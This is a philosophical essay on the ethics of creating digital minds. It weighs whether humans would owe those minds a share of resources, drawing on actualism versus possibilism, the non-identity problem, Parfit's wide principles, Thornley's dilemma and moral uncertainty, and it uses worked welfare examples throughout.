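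This gives anyone who wants B a reason to act quickly. If they can create the minds before others agree on a rule, they don't have to persuade anyone that new lives are valuable, because even people who are neutral about creating the minds will accept the minds' claims to resources once they exist. For the same reason, someone who wants to protect existing humans on person-affecting grounds should want restrictions in place before anyone can make digital minds.

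Other reasons for favouring humans might still apply after digital minds are created. Shulman and Bostrom mention contractarian theories on which humans could be entitled to a correspondingly large share of resources if they were much more powerful than digital minds. They also consider the idea that communities may favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. But they point out that digital minds working as advisers or personal assistants might be more closely tied to our communities than human strangers on the other side of the world. The argument from power might not help humans in the long run either, because it would favour digital minds if they became more powerful than humans.

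### What the humans ought to do, or what they will do?

Saul expects to share because he expects to do his duty. If he instead knew that he and the other humans would keep everything when the time came, it wouldn't be obvious whether he should plan around his duty or around what they would actually do.

Philosophers have argued about this using the case of Professor Procrastinate, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). A student asks Procrastinate to review a paper. It would be best for her to agree and write the review, second best to decline, because the student would then find a reviewer who isn't as good, and worst to agree and never write it. She could write the review if she agreed, but she wouldn't.

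Actualists think she ought to decline, because we should judge her choice by what she would actually do next. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) defends a version of this view. Possibilists, such as Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman, think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do. They object that actualism lets people escape their duties merely by being disposed to neglect them. Actualists answer that the possibilist's advice would lead to the worst result.

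Someone who ranks B best, A second and A+ worst, because A+ is unjust, faces the same kind of decision. A possibilist with this ranking should say that the humans ought to create the minds, since they can share afterwards. An actualist should say that the humans ought not to if they won't in fact share. Possibilists can soften their advice by adding a conditional obligation not to create the minds if the humans aren't going to share.

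Jackson and Pargetter accept that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that she ought to agree and write the review. She can't do both, but they think she can still avoid doing wrong. If she agreed and wrote the review, it would be false that she would fail to write it, so she would have had no duty to decline. Similarly, on this ranking, humans who created the minds and shared with them would have done nothing wrong, but humans who created them and kept everything couldn't excuse the creation by saying they could have shared.

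Actualism seems to help Saul in a less respectable way. If the humans will ignore their duty, they lose nothing by creating the minds, so his objection to creating them disappears. It would be perverse if he could defend creating the minds by saying that he was going to cheat them. An actualist doesn't have to accept this defence, because 90 minds would actually get less than justice requires, and that counts against creating them even if no human loses anything.

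### How likely is it that humans will share?

Saul probably won't know what the humans will do. *Probabilism* (2023) defends an alternative to both actualism and possibilism for cases where the future is open, meaning that nothing yet settles what people will freely choose. The natural approach is then to consider how likely each choice is.

Suppose the minds' work would first raise each human from 100 to 105, and let *p* be the probability that the humans later share and everyone ends up at 40. If the humans create the minds, each human can expect

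105(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 105 − 65*p*

This is more than 100 only if *p* is less than 1/13, or about 7.7%. So the humans can expect to gain from creating the minds only if they are more than about 92% sure that they themselves won't do what justice requires. Each mind's expected shortfall from its just level is 20(1 − *p*).

| Probability of sharing | Expected change for each human, compared with A | Expected shortfall for each mind |
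|---|---|---|
| 0% | +5 | 20 |
| 5% | +1.75 | 19 |
| 10% | −1.5 | 18 |
| 50% | −27.5 | 10 |
| 100% | −60 | 0 |

If humans might not comply, their expected loss is therefore smaller, but only because the expected injustice to the minds is greater. Humans can create the minds without expecting a loss only if they expect each mind to go without at least 18 of the 20 it is owed.

An expected change of zero can also carry a serious risk. At *p* = 1/13, each human has a large chance of gaining 5 and a small chance of losing 60, and someone who cares most about avoiding large losses would refuse that bet. The risk may also grow, because the decision about sharing can come up repeatedly. If there is a 2% chance each year that a government will introduce the transfers, the chance of this happening within fifty years is about 64%. People would lose less from a late transfer, since they would have enjoyed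 their wealth in the meantime. But Ruth has to keep refusing for as long as the minds exist, because the humans need to share only once to reach B.

People may also misjudge what they themselves will do. Jennie Louise applies actualism and possibilism to someone who considers committing herself to a life of sacrifice, when the commitment may not actually lead to the best result it could. Humans who sincerely intend to share with digital minds are in a similar position. They would decide before they have to give anything up, and their good intentions are weak evidence of what they will do when sharing means giving up 60 each.

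### When someone else makes the second decision

The people who create digital minds may not be the people who decide on transfers. A company might create the minds this year, and a parliament might decide ten years later what to give them.

When different agents make the two decisions, much of the dispute between actualists and possibilists disappears. Possibilists say that Procrastinate ought to do the best *she* can, even if that includes things she won't do, but they don't ask her friends to assume she will do those things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, possibilists can agree that a friend who knows Procrastinate won't write the review should advise her to decline. If parliament controls the transfers, the best the company can do doesn't include sharing, so it has to consider what parliament is likely to decide.

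If parliament will share resources with the minds, the company imposes a loss on the other humans, unless it pays for the minds' claims itself. If parliament will refuse, the company creates minds that it knows others will treat unjustly. The company can't excuse itself by saying that parliament could have treated them better, just as a breeder who sells a puppy to a man she knows will starve it can't excuse herself by saying that he could have fed it.

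Parliament makes its decision after the company has created the minds. It can choose between A+ and B, but it can no longer choose A, so it can't use Saul's way of avoiding the problem. Its members may truthfully say that nobody consulted them. Like the stranger who finds a baby on the doorstep, they can blame the people who put them in this position, but not the minds.

Even when the same humans make both decisions, they may not fully control now what they will choose later. Some philosophers, called securitists, think that our present obligations depend on which courses of action we can now ensure by forming the right intentions. If I can't ensure today that I will act well in ten years, I should treat my future self much as I would treat another person when deciding what to do now. On this view, if the humans can do nothing now to ensure that the minds get their share, they have no better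 excuse for relying on their own later generosity than the company has for relying on parliament's.

### Blocking the transfers by law

Ruth could instead try to guarantee A+. Before anyone created the minds, she could persuade the humans to adopt a constitution that forbade transfers to the minds. If nobody could ever amend it, *p* would be zero, and the humans could create the minds without risking their 100.

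Shulman and Bostrom distinguish whether a compromise is attractive beforehand from whether it is permissible to carry out later. As a test, they suggest asking whether we could endorse the same arrangement for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. Their proposed limits on reproduction may pass this test, but Ruth's constitution lets the minds come into existence and then denies them what justice requires.

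Her best defence is that humans will create the minds only if the constitution protects human wealth, and a good life at 20 is better than no life. Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* describes a case that tests this defence. A couple signs a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over to a rich man as a slave. In the version that Kazez discusses in *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), the couple wants the $50,000 to buy a yacht, and the master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The child has a life worth living and doesn't wish he had never been born. If the couple hadn't signed, they would have had no child or, very probably, a different one.

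So the contract doesn't seem to leave the child worse off, yet almost everyone thinks the couple acted terribly. A commenter on Kazez's post suggests they wronged the child without harming him. He compares them to a flight attendant who bars a passenger from a plane out of prejudice. The plane crashes, so the attendant has saved the passenger's life, but she has still wronged him. If this is right, the humans can't defend the constitution merely by showing that the minds are better off than they would have been without it.

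Kazez also imagines a version without a sale. In one state everyone becomes a slave at 18, and in another everyone is free. A couple visiting the slave state conceive a child there because they don't want to wait until they get home. They haven't used the child to make money, but Kazez still thinks they have done something wrong. A company would be in much the same position if it created minds in a country where they could claim nothing, when it could have created other minds in a country that would treat them fairly.

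Kazez starts by requiring that a principle that condemns both couples not also condemn the enslaved Americans who had children before abolition, though she later wonders whether this requirement can be met. The commenter answers that the slaveholding society committed the wrong, not the parents. That seems right, and it counts against Ruth. Enslaved parents couldn't change the law that would harm their children, whereas Ruth is proposing such a law herself, to protect her own wealth.

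The comparison exaggerates what Ruth's constitution does, since a digital mind at 20 might be free, enjoy its work and lack only an equal share of resources. Many people think slavery is wrong even when the slave is comfortable, but they needn't think every unequal division is wrong. In one respect, though, the minds have a stronger complaint than the slave child. The couple couldn't have given that child a better life, while the humans could run the very same minds without the constitution. If the humans would have created them anyway, the constitution leaves each mind 20 worse off, and the non-identity problem doesn't arise.

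### Designing minds that don't object

Humans could make minds that support human privileges, instead of preventing the minds from getting what they claim. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds with high welfare might keep such an arrangement stable even if they greatly outnumbered humans. They compare protecting human wealth with the support that societies already give to minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. The case for the arrangement seems stronger if the minds themselves endorse it.

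They then ask whether it is objectionable to engineer the minds' preferences to secure their consent. Few people mind when parents teach children to respect their elders, but many would object if parents altered sperm or eggs to produce an obedient child. A child can question what its parents teach, whereas this kind of engineering bypasses the child's mind.

Programmers may have to give a digital mind some preferences, but that doesn't make every choice of preferences acceptable. Suppose Kavka's couple could select an embryo that would grow up glad to be a slave. The child's gladness would hardly improve the contract, and many people would think it made things worse. Consent is poor evidence that an arrangement is fair if someone produced the consent to protect the arrangement.

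Much depends on whether the engineers make minds that need less or minds that accept less. Shulman and Bostrom describe minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that somebody press a certain red button at least once. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, such a mind could have a welfare of 100 while using very little electricity. It would be as well off as the humans, so it would have no equality-based claim for the engineers to suppress. If welfare consists in pleasure, the button will help only if the mind enjoys it. But if a mind could be at 40 and its makers leave it at 20, believing that 20 is its proper place, it is still worse off than it could be, whatever it says about the arrangement.

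People can give up things they are entitled to, and perhaps digital minds could too. Their agreement would be worth more if they understood why their makers gave them a preference not to claim their share, and if they could change that preference. But then they might decide to claim their share after all, and humans would lose the guarantee they had wanted when they created the preference.

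## What if the humans who lose are not yet born?

A company might create digital minds a century before any parliament makes humans share resources with them. By then, everyone who was alive when the minds were created would probably be dead, and the humans who had to share would have been born later. They would have 40 each instead of 100. But they might never have been born if the company had held back, so it isn't clear that the company harmed them.

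### Depletion and conservation

The difficulty comes from an example of Parfit's in which a country can either conserve or deplete its natural resources. If it depletes them, people live slightly better for a while, and then life becomes much worse. This seems plainly bad for the people who live after the resources run out.

However, the choice also affects who those people are. People would take different jobs and meet different partners under the two policies, and even couples who would have met anyway would conceive at different times and so have different children. Parfit says these effects spread over time rather than fade, until two quite different sets of people exist. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, thinks that after several generations, probably nobody alive would have existed otherwise.

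A woman born into the depleted world can't complain that depletion made her worse off, because her life is worth living and she would never have existed under conservation. This is the non-identity problem, in which a choice that changes who will exist can greatly lower the quality of life without being worse for anyone.

### Transfers after 5 years and after 100

Creating digital minds would probably change people's jobs and daily lives at least as much as a resource policy would. Suppose the 10 humans in the running example are 4, 12, 20 and so on up to 76 years old when the company creates the minds. Everyone lives to 80, and a baby replaces each person who dies. When transfers start, every living human falls from 100 to 40.

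If transfers start after 5 years, nine of the original humans are still alive. Each would have had 100 if nobody had created the minds, so on a narrow view creating the minds harms all nine. The tenth human is a one-year-old, conceived after the minds were created. If her parents would have had her anyway, creating the minds harms her too. But if the minds changed her parents' lives even slightly, she probably would not have existed without the minds.

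If transfers start after 100 years, all of the original humans will be dead by then. The ten humans alive at that point will have 40 each. Without the minds, ten other people would probably have lived instead and had 100 each. On a narrow view, creating the minds harms none of the ten humans who have 40.

Longer lives would change this. If everyone lived to 150, six of the original ten would still be alive after a century.

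| Transfers start after | Original humans harmed, if people live to 80 | If people live to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9 | 10 |
| 100 years | 0 | 6 |

The six would lose less than people who faced the transfers for most of their lives. The youngest would have 46 years left when the transfers started, and the oldest only 6. If people lived for 300 years, all ten would live to face the transfers in either case.

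Uploading could make the count harder, because an uploaded human might still be running a century later, as several copies. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses cases in which one person divides into several to argue that person-affecting views either lose their apparent advantages over impersonal views or turn out not to be very person-affecting.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the implication of the table's second row. They say that on a strict person-affecting view, we would presumably have no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries if the humans who lose are in a future generation and our choice changes who is born into it.

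The later humans can still say that the *transfers* make them worse off, because they exist however parliament votes. But they owe the transfers. Their better complaint is against whoever created the minds, and the non-identity problem rules that one out.

The non-identity problem undermines later humans' complaint only if creating the minds changes who is born. Suppose the company seals the minds in a bunker where they affect nobody for a century, and parliament then discovers them. The same humans would have been born without the minds, so each of them is 60 worse off because of the company. This is awkward for anyone who defends creating the minds as a mere addition, because the later humans' complaint is stronger the less the minds affect anyone at first.

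A narrow view also gives companies a reason to delay transfers. A company that expected transfers after 5 years could lobby to postpone them for a century. On a narrow view, its decision to create the minds would then harm no humans, or only a few long-lived ones, but the minds would go a hundred years without resources they were already owed as a matter of justice.

### The climate objection

Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject a strict person-affecting view because it implies that we have no moral reason to limit the damage climate change does to future generations, and that we might have a reason not to if limiting it burdened people alive now. Parfit imagines a cheap energy policy that causes floods, droughts and hurricanes centuries later. The disasters kill many people, but the policy isn't worse even for those it kills, because they would otherwise never have existed.

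*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that some of the people whom climate change will affect will exist whatever we do, so a strict view can count the harm to them. A four-year-old today may well live through much of this century's damage. But this reply fails for later centuries, and the post concedes that preventing climate harm seems good even when it changes the identity of everyone born afterwards.

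The better reply is that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two claims. We can deny that there is any reason to create happy people without holding that an act is good only if it makes somebody better off. In Parfit's example, Clare can conceive a child now who will live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait, although conceiving now wouldn't be worse for the child she would have. They can think this and still believe that she has no reason to have a child at all.

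Someone who holds both beliefs can oppose the cheap energy policy. They can also oppose creating digital minds, even if transfers start after a century, because they believe that the minds' good lives don't count in favour of creating them and that it is bad that ten humans will have 40 when ten others could have had 100.

Clare will have one child either way, but creating the minds leads to 100 individuals instead of 10, so we need some way to decide which of the 100 to compare with the ten humans who would otherwise have lived. Meacham's method of pairing different people across outcomes could do this. It doesn't matter whom we pair, since everybody in B has 40. Any ten of them fall short by 600 in total, just as the original humans did when they made the transfers themselves.

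### Does the restriction fail for choices too?

Existing humans might reply that they object to what somebody is choosing to do and never meant to rank outcomes. Boonin-Vail treated Narveson's idea about making people happy in a similar way.

Parfit calls the principle behind this idea the "Person-affecting Restriction". Under it, the part of morality concerned with well-being should be explained entirely by what is good or bad for the people our acts affect. He sees its appeal, because if we simply want more happiness in the world, we seem to treat people as containers for it.

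But he argues that the restriction fails as clearly for acts as for outcomes. If depletion would greatly lower the quality of life in the further future, we have a reason not to choose it, even if we can predict that it will be worse for no one. So some reasons against acting don't depend on anyone being worse off.

This seems right, but it weakens the existing humans' complaint less than one might expect. Someone can reject the restriction that *only* effects on particular people matter here and still think those effects matter a great deal. The nine humans who lose resources after 5 years keep their complaint, and the losses of people after 100 years may now count as well.

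Some philosophers would rather accept the conclusion about depletion than give up the principle. Boonin (2019) defends this position in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*. As Parfit reports the argument, Boonin compares a woman who conceives a less healthy child for her own convenience with rich people who don't give the fairly small sum that could save a distant child. Both could make things go much better with little sacrifice, but Boonin argues that we aren't always required to do so. Parfit answers that when the better choice would be worse for nobody and have no other moral flaw, it is hard to see what could excuse making things much worse.

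Thomas Schwartz had also denied that we have an obligation to protect the quality of life in the further future. This reminded McMahan of a joke that defines "outsmart" as embracing the conclusion of your opponent's reductio ad absurdum.

On a middle view, a loss matters more if it makes a particular person worse off, so the nine humans' losses would count for more than those of people born later. Wilkinson (2024) allows this extra weight only when we have special duties to the people affected, and thinks most policy decisions affecting reproduction don't involve such duties. On this account, a government might owe its living citizens special protection from the transfers, while a foreign company with no ties to them should care as much about whoever is alive in a century as about those citizens.

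### Parfit's wide principles

In 2017 Parfit thought he could explain what is wrong with depletion without abandoning person-affecting ideas. His Wide Principle counts a life worth living as a benefit to the person who has it. Depletion is therefore in one way worse than conservation, which would have given a much greater benefit to the different people who would have existed instead.

The Wide Principle also avoids a circular ranking. Suppose that in outcome A Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80, in outcome B Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60, and in outcome C Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80. If we consider only people who exist in both outcomes being compared, A is worse than B for Tom, B is worse than C for Harry, and C is worse than A for Dick. Under the Wide Principle, all three are equally good because each gives one person 80 years and another 60.

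Opponents of digital minds might welcome the principle because it makes the losses of humans who aren't yet born count again. But it also makes the minds' own lives count, because if people who owe their existence to depletion can benefit from existing, so can a digital mind at 40. Opponents can't accept the principle for later humans and reject it for the minds without pointing to a relevant difference between the two.

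The principle doesn't add up everyone's benefits, which would put B well ahead of A. Parfit's Wide Collective Principle compares outcomes by their total benefit, while his Wide Individual Principle compares them by how much each person benefits. His Wide Dual Principle combines the two, so an outcome can be better in one way and worse in the other. B, for example, gives people four times as much benefit as A in total, but only two-fifths as much each.

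Parfit doesn't say exactly how to balance the benefit to each person against the total benefit to all. He thinks a million people at a well-being level of 1,000 would be better than 100 billion people at 1, although the second group has a hundred times the total. Roughly, he says that benefits to each matter more than benefits to all. He finds it harder to choose between some number of people at 100 and twice as many at 75. So the Dual Principle weakens the case against creating the minds, because their lives count for something, but someone who accepts it could still prefer A.

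Parfit also leaves room for giving existing people priority when we act. Suppose Jack is 70 and about to die. We can either give him one more year or cause someone who will live to 80 to be born instead of someone else who will live to 60. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack, even though the outcome would be worse. Similarly, the nine humans might have a special claim on people deciding now whether to create minds.

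But he warns that if every generation favours itself in this way, they may together "wreck the Earth". Something similar could happen with digital minds if each generation benefited from the minds' work and left the next to meet their claims on resources.

### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley uses the non-identity problem to argue against every person-affecting view, which in his sense never requires us to create people with good lives when all else is equal. He asks whether we may create Amy at 1 when we could instead create Bobby at 100. He calls a view narrow if it permits either choice and wide if it requires us to create Bobby. (Parfit's Wide Principle is about which outcomes are better, so it isn't a wide view in this sense.)

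For narrow views, Thornley adds the option of creating both of them at 10. There are three things a narrow view might then say:

- We may still create Amy alone at 1, although she could have had 10 and the only other person would also have had a good life.
- We may create both at 10, although this costs Bobby 90 for the sake of adding Amy's mediocre life.
- We must create Bobby alone, although we were free to create Amy until somebody added an option that it would be wrong to choose.

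He compares the last to a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when he hears that there is also cherry.

The joke is a little unfair, because news about cherry pie gives nobody a reason to prefer blueberry, whereas the new option means that Amy could have been better off. But Thornley answers that this complaint also backfires, because acting on it would stop Amy from existing.

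Wide views have trouble when the choices come one after the other. Suppose that one lever decides whether Amy exists and a second decides whether Bobby does. On a wide view, we may create Amy and, as a separate choice, decline to create Bobby. But if someone ties the levers together so that we must create exactly one person, creating Amy becomes wrong. It is strange that tying the levers together should matter when the result for Amy and Bobby is the same.

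A wide view could instead say that anyone who has created Amy must later create Bobby. Then, to advise a friend on whether to have a child, we would first need to know about every child she has had or decided not to have. In a revised abstract, Thornley describes the problem for wide views as a trilemma too.

Thornley reports a reply suggested by the philosopher Olle Risberg. Tying the levers together also removes the options of creating both people and creating neither, and perhaps we may create Amy alone only when those options are available. Thornley answers with a case that has four buttons, for Amy, Bobby, both and neither. On Risberg's suggestion, we may press the button for Amy alone, which no one attracted to wide views would want to allow.

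This matters for digital minds because developers could easily make such decisions one at a time. A company with one server might have to choose between running a mind at welfare level 1 and a different mind at level 100. With two servers, it could run the first mind this year and leave the other server idle next year. On a permissive wide view, running only the first mind is wrong with one server but not with two, though the same mind ends up running at the same level.

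Thornley concludes that, all else equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that anyone must create the 90 minds, because existing humans would lose 60 each and the duty may not hold when others lose something.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

Someone might reasonably give each of these views some credence. Suppose she gives a probability *c* to a view that adds up everyone's benefits and 1 − *c* to a narrow view, and expects the original ten humans to pay the transfers. Creating the minds and sharing is 3,000 better than creating nobody on the first view and 600 worse on the second. It therefore has the higher expected value if

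3,000*c* > 600(1 − *c*)

or if *c* is more than one in six. If there were 900 minds at 40 instead of 90, one in sixty would be enough, and with 9,000 minds one in six hundred. If the transfers fell only on people who would not otherwise exist, the narrow view would count no loss, and any credence at all in the other view would do.

A view that she hardly believes can therefore determine the answer if there are enough minds. That is a reason to be suspicious of the method. It assumes that a point of welfare has the same importance on both views, but neither view implies this.

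Shulman and Bostrom say that how we should divide resources between existing humans and super-beneficiaries depends on how we handle moral uncertainty about population ethics (they cite Greaves and Ord 2017). On one approach, we should spend all our resources on creating super-beneficiaries even if we think this is unlikely to be the best use of them. On the approach Shulman and Bostrom find more plausible, we should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if we think it would probably be better to use everything for super-beneficiaries.

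In the running example, humans could do this by creating fewer minds, but not by giving the minds less than justice requires, because doubts about the value of creating minds don't weaken the claims of minds that already exist. If humans created 10 minds instead of 90, each starting at 20, and the minds still gained 3 for every 1 that the humans gave up, everyone would end up at 80. Each human would lose 20 instead of 60, and ten minds would have very good lives. The humans could add more minds later if they became convinced that they should, but a society that had started with 90 couldn't go back to 10 without ending lives that now count.
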